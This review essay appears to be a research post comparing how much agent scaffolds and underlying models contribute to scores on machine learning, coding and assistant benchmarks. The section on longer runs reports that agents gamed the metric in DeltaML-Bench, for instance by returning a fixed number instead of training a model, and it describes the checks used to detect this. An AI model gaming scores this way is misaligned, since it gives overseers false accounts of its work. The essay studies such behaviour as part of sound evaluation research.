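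Removing retrieval lowered the agent's MLE-bench score by 11.2 points. The agent could retrieve relevant public solutions to the benchmark's old competitions, so at least some of this effect comes from outside knowledge rather than better search.

K-LIVE helps check whether memorization drives the component effects. On the 13 new competitions, removing iteration lowered performance by 34.4 percentile points, and using three agents lowered it by 8.8. On the 12 permanent ones, the drops were 33.8 and 8.2. The effects barely change when memorized solutions can't help. However, these percentiles leave out runs without a valid submission, which makes the configurations that fail most often look better than they are.

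K-LIVE can't show how much memorization inflates MLE-bench scores, because a medal rate and a percentile rank have no common scale. The paper also reports a medal rate of 58.9% on MLE-bench competitions from before 2020 and 50.7% on those from 2022 and 2023. Memorization could explain the gap, but so could the advantage that modern tools have over old leaderboards. The dates also look doubtful, because the paper counts 18 competitions before 2020 and 33 from 2022–2023, while the years Toledo and colleagues list for the same 75 competitions give 32 before 2020 and 17 from 2022 onward.

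Live rankings are also hard to compare because the human competitors keep improving. The baseline agent's average rank fell from the 85th percentile to the 81st within 30 days of submission. A fair comparison on live competitions has to score all configurations against the same day's leaderboard.

### Sampling as the baseline

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) supplies the control that the other two studies lack by testing two simple methods. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the program with the best validation score. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random few that ran successfully, asks for a new batch, and repeats this for several generations. It does not favor the better programs along the way, so it has almost no search policy.

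Gideoni and colleagues compared sequential sampling and independent sampling with AIDE on ten low-complexity MLE-bench competitions. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, near-identical prompts, one GPU and 24 hours. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, and independent sampling beat it on two. AIDE and sequential sampling each earned five medals, and independent sampling earned three.

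AIDE earned a bronze medal on Spooky Author with a log loss of 0.2883. Sequential sampling scored 0.4031 and independent sampling 0.4468, which is worse than the median human entry. In a competition to predict New York taxi fares, AIDE did worst of the three, with about twice the error of independent sampling.

The paper reports only one score per method and competition, so these results are weak evidence. If sequential sampling and AIDE were equally good, sequential sampling would still win at least six of ten competitions 38% of the time. Single runs also vary a lot. With o3, the greedy agent built by Toledo and colleagues won silver on Spooky Author in 17 of 20 attempts and no medal in the other three. The comparison can't establish that sequential sampling is better than AIDE, but it gives no sign that AIDE's greedy policy performs well enough to justify its complexity. The evidence against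 independent sampling is somewhat stronger, because an equally good method would win two or fewer of the ten competitions only about 5% of the time.

Even the simple baselines needed some scaffolding, because first drafts for these competitions almost never ran without errors. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave both baselines a loop that debugs each program until it works. Because each independent sample is debugged this way, independent sampling is a much stronger baseline here than the one-round agent in *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*.

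Outside Kaggle, Gideoni and colleagues compared the same methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves an archive of programs and has tens of adjustable settings. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and independent sampling on four. On ten optimization problems with 50 programs each, both sampling methods won on eight. Because of the cost, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem. But one of its creators, Robert Lange, helped with the runs, and Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of its settings, so the system was probably not set up carelessly.

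These experiments also show how much a prompt can distort a comparison. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the best known result and hints about where to place the circles. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in three of three runs. With a prompt that only described the problem, it did so in one of three. The prompt with hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because the hints address mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. Giving every method the same prompt can therefore be unfair if that prompt was tuned for one of them.

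For a different problem, a mathematical inequality, every method stalled at a bound of 0.3521 (lower is better). When the researchers themselves rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. That change improved the bound more than any choice of search algorithm did.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Metaxas, 2026), a later study, separates the value of feedback from the value of an archive. It gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 optimization problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. Every model call counted toward that limit, and each program tested counted as additional tokens. Simple refinement, which revises one program at a time using its test results, scored 133 points above independent sampling and 158 above Metaxas's version of ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive of earlier programs. Starting new attempts from the best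 program so far added no clear gain. ShinkaEvolve used more tokens per new program because every prompt included old ones, and it also gained less from each program it tested.

### When elaborate search helps

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its system, CodeEvolve, evolves several populations of programs in parallel and sometimes copies the best ones from one population to another. It also gives the model programs from elsewhere in the search as inspiration and has a model rewrite the prompts. The ablations compare the full system with "naive evolution", which lacks these features, and with "no evolution", which keeps sending the initial prompt and starting program. All three versions used the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, with three runs per problem.

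The full system found the best single result on all nine mathematical problems and had the best average on all but two. When packing 26 circles, naive evolution needed more than twice as many program evaluations to match the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat the published result of AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind.

On that last problem, CodeEvolve's best sum of radii was 2.93957, less than 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. An improvement this small can still be a new mathematical record, but with three runs per configuration, whether a configuration beats AlphaEvolve can depend on luck. In a separate analysis of three runs of the full system, one fell short of AlphaEvolve's result.

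Teams of agents also do well in some settings. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares agent teams on tasks in biomedicine and language-model training, with the model, total compute and starting program held fixed. On all four tasks, the full team beat every version with one component removed. On a task about communication between cells, making the agents work independently cut the score from 0.924 to 0.435.

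The difference in budgets probably explains much of the disagreement. A candidate program for a mathematical problem usually runs for a few minutes at most, so a search can test hundreds or thousands. CodeEvolve evaluated 2,261 programs across three runs on the 32-circle problem. A Kaggle program may train for hours, and the baseline agent in the components study had only ten rounds. A diverse population is most useful once simple refinement has stalled, and a short search may end before that happens. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites experiments by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse as the budget changed.

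The comparison also depends on the unit of the budget. In their ablations, Assumpção and colleagues measured progress per program evaluated, while Metaxas counted tokens. A system that puts several old programs into each prompt will look better per evaluation than per token. Counting evaluations is fairer when running a program costs much more than writing it, as in most machine learning engineering, so Metaxas's result may not hold on Kaggle.

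Knowledge in the prompt could also contribute. CodeEvolve's rewritten prompts can accumulate hints about the problem that the "no evolution" baseline never gets. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately gave every method a minimal prompt in their main mathematical comparison.

The baselines also differ. The "no evolution" baseline returns to the same, often trivial, starting program every time, so it is easier to beat than sequential sampling, which shows the model its earlier working programs. *AutoScientists* removes one part at a time from a system designed to work as a whole. This can show that a part matters within that system, but a single agent with the same compute and a good debugging loop might still do as well as the whole team.

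Finally, the models differed widely in ability. On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and its best run reached 2.616. With Gemini 2.5 models, Gideoni and colleagues got 2.63598 from ShinkaEvolve, equal to CodeEvolve's best.

Published comparisons rarely let readers check these explanations. *Lineage Is Memory* also cites an audit by Yang and Shi, which found that none of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking had been compared with a random search on an equal budget.

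### Steps for a sound scaffold ablation

The problems in these studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to measure a scaffold's effect.

1. **Fix the model.** Use the same version, sampling settings and reasoning effort throughout. This includes any second model that reads outputs or rewrites prompts.

2. **Give every method the same information.** Match the prompts, tools, retrieval library and starting program. Since a prompt can suit one method and harm another, repeat the comparison with a minimal prompt and with each method's own prompt.

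3. **Rerun the old scaffold on the new machines.** The 10.7 points that AIDE gained in a new environment show the danger of copying its score from an earlier paper. Check the tasks as well. The researchers behind *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) repaired MLE-bench tasks that leaked their answers and published the exact code changes.

4. **Match the budget that limits the work.** For Kaggle tasks this is usually GPU time, but report tokens and money too, and count failed programs. The budget also has to be large enough for differences to appear. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) restricts its six-hour ablations to 15 competitions with small datasets, because training on larger ones leaves time for too few rounds. Its findings about individual components may therefore not hold for large datasets.

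5. **Include plain sampling.** Run independent sampling and simple refinement on the full budget, with the same debugging loop as the elaborate method. A single draft is not an adequate baseline.

6. **Use one selector.** Apply the same rule for choosing the final program to every method. Afterwards, report the best true score among the candidates as well, to show whether a scaffold failed to find a good program or failed to recognize it.

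7. **Change one component at a time, then test combinations.** In the components study, adding three agents, memory and planning together did 3.4 points worse than the sum of their separate effects.

8. **Repeat the runs.** Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten per competition and preferably 20. Compare the methods task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

9. **Freeze the winner and test it again.** Use fresh runs, and data that played no part in the search.

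The eighth step involves a trade-off between the number of competitions and the number of runs on each. Toledo and colleagues prefer ten runs on each of 22 competitions to three runs on each of 75, which is about the same total number of runs. Their choice measures performance on each competition much more precisely. But three runs on each of 75 competitions give a better estimate of the average effect on similar tasks, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

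The ninth step matters because a search through many noisy scores tends to pick lucky ones. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with programs that search for scaffolds, using problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the validation problems and the test problems for every automatically designed scaffold, but by only about 5 points for a simple majority vote over several answers, so the harder test explains only part of the drop. After ten fresh evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling scored almost the same.

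Selection can also favor programs that exploit a flaw in the scoring. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes an audit that re-executed candidate programs and eliminated a fivefold headline result, along with the ranking of strategies it had produced on that task.

*MLExpert* includes a good example of a final test. It developed a scaffold on the 2025 AIME problems, froze it, and then ran it with new model calls on the problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The final test needs its own share of the budget. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) finds that sparse feedback can be enough to guide a search, while choosing the winner benefits from more careful tests of the leading candidates.

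### The limits of testing one model

Even a perfect ablation measures the scaffold's effect on only one model. A debugging loop should help less if the model's first drafts usually run, and prompts that encourage reasoning help most if the model reasons well. The components study notes that teams might do better with models that follow instructions more reliably, and that planning might help weaker models. The three Kaggle studies used mainly models from 2025, so their estimates could already be out of date.

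Testing a scaffold with more models doesn't necessarily show whether the gains come from the search or the model. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with four additional models on the 32-circle problem, and without retuning, it beat AlphaEvolve's result with three of them. This is good evidence that the system works with different models. But the detailed ablations used only Qwen3-Coder-30B, so a simpler search might have done just as well with the stronger models.

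A fixed-model experiment also can't show how much of a leaderboard gain comes from the model, or whether a stronger model would also gain the eight points that the new operators and tree search added to R1's medal rate. Answering either question requires testing at least two models in both scaffolds.

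## Experiments that change both the model and the scaffold

The smallest experiment of this kind pairs each of two models with each of two scaffolds, which gives four scores. The scaffold's main effect is the gain from switching scaffolds, averaged over the two models. The model's main effect is the gain from switching models, averaged over the two scaffolds. The interaction is the scaffold's gain with one model minus its gain with the other. If the interaction is zero, the two gains add up.

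### Four scores from DeltaML-Bench

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) runs this experiment on real research code. Each of its 48 tasks is based on a recent machine learning paper. The agent receives the paper, its code, the dataset and the published result, and has to beat that result using one H100 GPU. Any improvement counts as a success. Nearly half the tasks involve computer vision, and most of the rest involve time series, molecules and other graphs, or tables of data.

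In the plain scaffold, Modular, the model takes one action at a time, such as running a command, and receives the result before taking the next. The researchers' own scaffold, ARG, explores a tree of solutions, develops several promising ones in parallel, analyzes failures before debugging them, and selects which parts of the earlier work to show the model. The table gives success rates in percent over four six-hour runs per task.

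| | Modular | ARG | Gain from ARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | +24.5 |
| Gain from GPT-5 | −15.1 | +3.7 | |

Someone who tested only with Modular would conclude that Claude is much the better model. With ARG, GPT-5 is slightly ahead. The main effects are +15.1 points for ARG and −5.7 for GPT-5, and the interaction is 18.8 points, larger than either. (Some numbers recur in these calculations because 33.9 happens to equal 24.5 plus 9.4.)

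Suppose a team moves from Claude with Modular to GPT-5 with ARG, and its success rate rises by 9.4 points. If the team changes the scaffold first, the switch to ARG adds 5.7 points and the switch to GPT-5 adds another 3.7. If it changes the model first, the switch to GPT-5 lowers the success rate by 15.1 points and the switch to ARG then raises it by 24.5. Both calculations are correct, so the credit each change gets depends on which one the team makes first.

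### What an average over both orders means

A common solution is to average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be changed. This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among the players. In this example, the scaffold's Shapley value is (5.7 + 24.5) / 2 = 15.1 points, and the model's is (3.7 − 15.1) / 2 = −5.7 points.

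*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the method to financial forecasts and lists its attractive properties. The shares always add up to the total. Two factors that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a factor that never changes the result gets a share of zero. If the total is a sum of several scores, each factor's share is the sum of its shares of those scores.

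With only two factors, the Shapley value gives each of them half of the interaction. Starting from Claude with Modular, changing only the scaffold adds 5.7 points, changing only the model subtracts 15.1, and the interaction between the two changes adds 18.8. Each factor therefore gets 9.4 points from the interaction. This equal split is a fairness convention, and the data don't show that the model and the scaffold each caused half of the interaction.

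Switching to GPT-5 lowers performance by 15.1 points with Modular and raises it by 3.7 with ARG. The −5.7 is the average of these two changes, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is the weaker model, and it doesn't match the change with either scaffold. It would be a useful forecast only for someone equally likely to use either one.

*CO-GRAFT* (2026) has a more extreme example. The study let a model trained by reinforcement learning take over different combinations of roles in an AI search agent, such as reasoning and decision-making. With one Llama model, handing over reasoning alone added 0.1 points, yet reasoning had a Shapley value of 10.3. Nearly all of its benefit appeared only when the trained model also took over other roles, mainly decision-making. With a Qwen model, reasoning alone added 18.8 points and had a Shapley value of 20.6. A reader could not tell from the two Shapley values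 alone that the Llama result depends on changing two roles together.

Percentages of variance, another common summary, also require a choice about where to count the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into four parts: model, scaffold, interaction and differences between repeated runs. Its "harness share" is the scaffold's part plus the interaction. If we ignore differences between runs, the four DeltaML-Bench scores give 65% of the variation to the scaffold, 9% to the model and 25% to the interaction. The harness share would be 91%, or 65% if the interaction were counted with the model. I would not trust any of these percentages unless the four scores were reported with them.

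### How solid the four scores are

We can roughly estimate the noise from the per-task results in the appendix of *DeltaML-Bench*. If we treat the 48 tasks as a random sample, the standard error is about 6 points for Claude's gain from ARG, 5 for GPT-5's gain, and 6.5 for the interaction. Claude's gain could easily be zero. GPT-5's gain is about five standard errors from zero and the interaction almost three, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

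However, an oddity in the same appendix may inflate the interaction. The appendix lists the tasks alphabetically, and with Modular, GPT-5 succeeded in 17.7% of its six-hour runs on the first 24 tasks but in only one of 96 runs on the last 24. The other three pairings did about equally well on both halves. ARG's running times with GPT-5 also change at exactly this point, from under 0.8 hours on each of the first 24 tasks to at least three hours on each of the last 24.

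Moukpe and colleagues adjusted ARG's limits to suit each task, but there is no obvious reason for suitable limits to depend on alphabetical order. Perhaps they ran the tasks in two batches, with different settings or a fault in one. On the first 24 tasks alone, ARG added 4.2 points for Claude and 17.7 for GPT-5. That is still an interaction of 13.5 points, so the basic finding probably holds, but the full 18.8 may be too high.

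The study also doesn't show why ARG helped. It didn't ablate ARG's components, so the gain could come from the tree search, the parallel solutions, the analysis of failures or the handling of memory. In the experiments with a single model, better operators mattered more than better search policies, and the same could be true here. Extra computation probably doesn't explain GPT-5's gain, since GPT-5 used slightly fewer tokens with ARG than with Modular (10.3 million per run against 11.2 million) and much less time (2.4 hours against 4.2). Claude used about eight times as many tokens with ARG and gained little.

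Even an ablation would need to test more than one model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that the way components interfered with each other reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. It also found 183 cases in which a component helped more when more of the others were present. A developer who adds one component at a time and keeps only those that help immediately would miss such combinations.

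### Longer runs and cheating

Moukpe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two twelve-hour runs per task. GPT-5's score rose from 15.6% with Modular to 49.0% with ARG, while Claude's fell from 22.9% to 19.8%. The gain from Claude with Modular to GPT-5 with ARG was now 26.1 points. The scaffold's Shapley value stayed at about 15 points, but the model's rose from −5.7 to about +11, although the models and scaffolds had the same names as before.

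With ARG, Claude's runs averaged 1.7 hours under the six-hour limit but only 0.8 hours under the twelve-hour limit, and its token use fell by two-thirds. Moukpe and colleagues can't say why. Either Claude ended the runs early or something in the setup stopped them. If the setup stopped them, the drop in Claude's success rate reflects neither the model's ability nor the search method.

Both experiments allowed 24 hours per task in total, so they also compare fewer long runs with more short ones. For GPT-5 with ARG, four six-hour runs produced at least one success on 62.5% of the tasks and two twelve-hour runs did so on 56.2%, a difference of only three tasks. With 12 hours in total, a single twelve-hour run succeeded 49.0% of the time, while the standard pass@k formula applied to the six-hour results gives a pass@2 of 47.2%. One long run therefore did as well as two short ones with a perfect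 selector, and it needs no selector. These comparisons give equal time limits but not equal computation, since GPT-5 with ARG used less than half of its available time on average.

In some runs, the agent cheated on the metric, for example by returning a fixed number instead of training a model. The researchers looked for this with automatic checks of the code, saved models and logs, and with language models that read the code and the record of each run. With Modular, they flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs, compared with 10.9% and 9.4% for GPT-5. They flagged no runs with ARG.

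A scaffold that eliminated cheating would be valuable in itself, but the evidence that ARG does so is weak. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their checks miss cheating or flag honest work, and they warn against assuming that ARG prevents cheating elsewhere. Cheating also makes the success rates harder to interpret. On one industrial defect detection task, the checks flagged all four of Claude's six-hour runs with Modular, yet all four count as successes. Without those four successes, Claude's success rate with Modular would be at most 22.4% instead of 24.5%, and its gain from ARG would be at least 7.8 points.

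### Other experiments on machine learning tasks

In the original MLE-bench experiments, Chan and colleagues varied the scaffold and the model separately. They tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds, then tested the best one, AIDE, with three more models. The table gives the medal rates in percent.

| | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
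| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 | – | – |

Scores differ by 7.9 points across scaffolds and 13.9 across models, but both ranges depend on which scaffolds and models the researchers chose to include, so they don't show that the model matters more. The researchers left half of the 12 combinations of model and scaffold untested, and no two models share two scaffolds, so the interaction between model and scaffold can't be calculated. They also chose AIDE because it worked best with GPT-4o, and another scaffold might have suited o1-preview better.

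The stronger model seems to have mainly increased the share of attempts that produced a valid submission, while AIDE mainly increased the share of valid submissions that won medals. With AIDE, o1-preview made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. The shares of valid submissions that won medals were closer, at about 20% and 16%. With OpenHands instead of AIDE, GPT-4o made valid submissions almost as often (52.0%), but only about 8% of them won medals. A stronger model might therefore add less to a scaffold that already repaired every failed run.

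*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé et al., 2025) analyzes about 11,000 runs, totaling 264,000 GPU-hours, on all 75 MLE-bench competitions. The runs used six models and, by the paper's count, two scaffolds, though the methods section names three (AIDE and two successors from Meta). This is enough data to measure how model and scaffold interact, but the paper has no table of medal rates for each combination.

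Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied how diverse an agent's first ideas are. They recorded which type of machine learning model each of an agent's first five drafts planned to train, and calculated the entropy of these choices, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of drafts that use a given type. The entropy is zero if every draft uses the same type and rises as the choices spread out. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, two types made up 70% of AIDE's drafts, while four types made up 68% of the drafts from one of Meta's scaffolds.

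Agents with more diverse ideas won more medals, but this correlation partly reflects differences between models. The three strongest models averaged 3.5 types among their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the three weakest, and the strongest models may have won more medals for other reasons. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with DeepSeek R1 on MLE-bench Lite. They removed the parts of the prompts that encouraged variety and told the model to propose similar ideas. Medal rates fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and 8.4 points with tree search.

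About half of that drop came from two text normalization competitions, where agents kept trying the same large language model and running out of time. Variety helped there because it made agents more likely to try something they could finish. The test also instructed agents to propose similar ideas, so it probably overstates how much performance drops when an ordinary scaffold simply doesn't ask for variety. Still, the result suggests one way the scaffold and the model could interact. A scaffold that encourages variety would add less to a model that already proposes varied ideas.

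Results on *CORE-Bench v1.1*, in which agents reproduce the findings of published papers using the papers' code, come closer to a full grid of models and scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports accuracy on the benchmark's 39 tasks for three models, each in three scaffolds. One of the three is the model developer's own scaffold, which is Claude Code for the two Claude Opus models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

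| | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3–97.4 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Opus 4.6 in OpenCode but 19 fewer in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also ran at a high reasoning setting in OpenCode and a medium one in CORE-Agent. That difference can't explain the 33-point drop in its accuracy from OpenCode to CORE-Agent, because its accuracy in Codex CLI varied by only about 5 points across all the reasoning settings tested, from low to extra high.

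Two behaviors recorded in the logs may be more specific causes. CORE-Agent led the models to read answers off images of figures much more often. GPT-5.4 did so in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex CLI. Reading answers off figures usually worked when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite broken code from scratch, which succeeded 68% of the time across all scaffolds, compared with 95% for targeted repairs.

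*Life After Benchmark Saturation* concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The crossover in CORE-Agent supports this, but the paper's argument from results on individual tasks is less convincing. Opus 4.5 has the same accuracy in OpenCode and CORE-Agent but a different outcome on 12 of the 39 tasks, and choosing the best of its three scaffolds for each task would give 100% accuracy. These are single runs, so much of the disagreement could be luck, as it was for the two coding agents that Magnuson and colleagues compared.

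### General assistants and coding agents

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest full grid outside machine learning, with five models each tested in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses in advance. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and action. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

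The interaction was highly significant (p < 0.0001). On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. This excludes runs spoiled by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. If this pattern holds generally, better models will not make scaffolds irrelevant, because people will give those models harder tasks.

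The experiment has one serious flaw, which Starace acknowledges: the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two more structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus gained almost equally from those two, even though they organize the work quite differently, so the tools could explain much of the 28 points. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the results may not carry over to models that plan at length before acting.

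*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also finds that the ranking of models depends on the scaffold, based on customer-service tasks that pair each of three models with each of four scaffolds. But each pairing had only one run on each of 15 tasks, so a single lucky run raises a pairing's score by almost 7 points, and the changes in ranking could be noise.

For coding, the scaffold may affect token use more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks done in a computer terminal. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same way with both models. With a fixed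 number of tokens, the scaffold that uses the fewest could make many more attempts, which can be a large practical advantage even when success rates per attempt are equal.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used a statistical model to combine many scores from public coding benchmarks. For each agent and task it sets

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success probability p. The pair term covers the interaction and anything else that is specific to one run, including luck. This scale has an advantage over percentage points, which can produce an interaction merely because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The interaction in DeltaML-Bench survives the change of scale. ARG multiplied Claude's odds of success by 1.3 and GPT-5's by 4.9.

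Bulut analyzed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Across all runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and their particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data give little basis for dividing the credit for their results. Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap. In those runs, the model accounts for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%, though the scaffold's share is very uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding benchmark, the corresponding shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

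These shares seem to contradict DeltaML-Bench, where the scaffold's share was by far the largest. Much of the difference probably comes from which models and scaffolds each study includes. The runs on SWE-bench Verified span October 2023 to September 2026, so their models differ enormously, while DeltaML-Bench compares two leading models released within months of each other. When the models are very unequal, the model's share will be large even if a better scaffold would add 20 points to every agent's score.

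The attribution also depends on which scaffolds are compared. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* attributes 41.4% of the explained variation in its results to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. It tested three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific fields, including machine learning. Both scaffolds were simple loops that didn't search over alternative solutions. The 1.5% is good evidence that the choice between two similar loops hardly matters, but we can't infer much from it about scaffolds like AIDE or ARG.

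Researchers disagree about how large the interaction between model and scaffold is in coding. Bulut reports that Ge and colleagues found none, while Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of scaffolds often reversed between models. Bulut's own estimate falls between the two. The interaction term is statistically necessary but small, and the ranking of two models reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons. Bulut also predicted the scores of 36 pairings from the model's runs with other scaffolds and the scaffold's runs with other models. These predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Predictions that used only the model's average score with other scaffolds were off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold did not improve the predictions.

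### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

The best evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of frontier AI models. In February 2026, it published a comparison of its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. These products did not have a clear advantage, as they should have if scaffolds were a major source of ability.

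METR measured the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Before each action, Triframe generates several options, has copies of the model rate them, and carries out only the highest-rated one.

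To see whether the differences were more than noise, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Earlier tests with other models had also found no major improvement.

METR tested the objection that Claude Code might need more tokens, and raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. Other objections remain. METR's adaptation of the two products was somewhat rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better with it. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a person to check in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

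This last point affects how far the result extends. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay critical of METR's methods, argues that much of the recent improvement in AI's practical usefulness came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It wrongly says that METR never tests models in either tool, but its main argument could still be right because METR's tasks have no human user. A scaffold could make an agent much easier to work with without changing its unaided performance.

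The test also compares similar scaffolds. Claude Code, Codex and ReAct are all loops in which the model acts, sees the result and continues. AIDE and ARG instead keep a tree of complete solutions and decide which one to extend. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence that better prompts and tools around such a loop don't make a large difference, but much weaker evidence against search on tasks like those in MLE-bench.

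In a footnote, METR mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. This resembles DeltaML-Bench, where GPT-5 also gained far more than Claude from a scaffold that compares alternatives. The plain scaffolds are similar too, since DeltaML-Bench adapted Modular from METR's work, and METR calls its own Modular scaffold very similar to ReAct. But on GAIA, Opus 4.7 gained the most from structure and GPT-5.5 the least. The model versions and tools differ, so it is too early to say that either company's models generally need more scaffolding.

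### Which tasks make scaffolds matter

Differences between tasks probably explain more of the disagreement than differences between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which covers about 60,000 results from safety tests, found that the scaffold's average effect was small. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large, but explained only 1.5% of the variation. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ability with one fixed model, automatic improvements to the scaffold raised scores by 15 points on problems with the NumPy programming library but only 2 on software repairs in the Django project.

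DeltaML-Bench has some of the most useful evidence because it reports results by field.

| Success rate (%) | Claude, Modular | Claude, ARG | Claude's gain | GPT-5, Modular | GPT-5, ARG | GPT-5's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and other data | 25.0 | 52.8 | +27.8 | 25.0 | 58.3 | +33.3 |
| Computer vision | 27.2 | 26.1 | −1.1 | 6.5 | 23.9 | +17.4 |
| Graphs and molecules | 17.9 | 17.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 17.9 | +17.9 |
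| Time series | 25.0 | 18.8 | −6.2 | 6.2 | 40.6 | +34.4 |

On tables and other data, both models started at 25% and roughly doubled their success with ARG, so there is almost no interaction between model and scaffold. Models for tabular data usually train quickly, so a search can compare many candidates within the time limit and should help any competent model. However, there are only nine such tasks, and the study did not test this explanation.

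In computer vision and on graphs and molecules, ARG did not improve Claude's results but raised GPT-5's to about the same level. ARG may have fixed a problem GPT-5 had with Modular there, without adding any ability that a good simple loop lacks. If so, most of GPT-5's gain would disappear if the plain scaffold were better. METR's default scaffolds were already good enough that the companies' own products added nothing measurable, which fits this reading.

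Scaffolds therefore seem to matter under two conditions. The first is a quick and reasonably accurate score, which lets the scaffold compare many complete solutions. Kaggle tasks and DeltaML-Bench both provide one, whereas an agent repairing software for SWE-bench can't see the tests that decide its grade. The second is a weak starting scaffold, such as a loop that stops within minutes, lacks a necessary tool or leads the model into bad habits. Gains over a weak scaffold can be large, but they should shrink once the fault is fixed, and they are little evidence of how much search helps.

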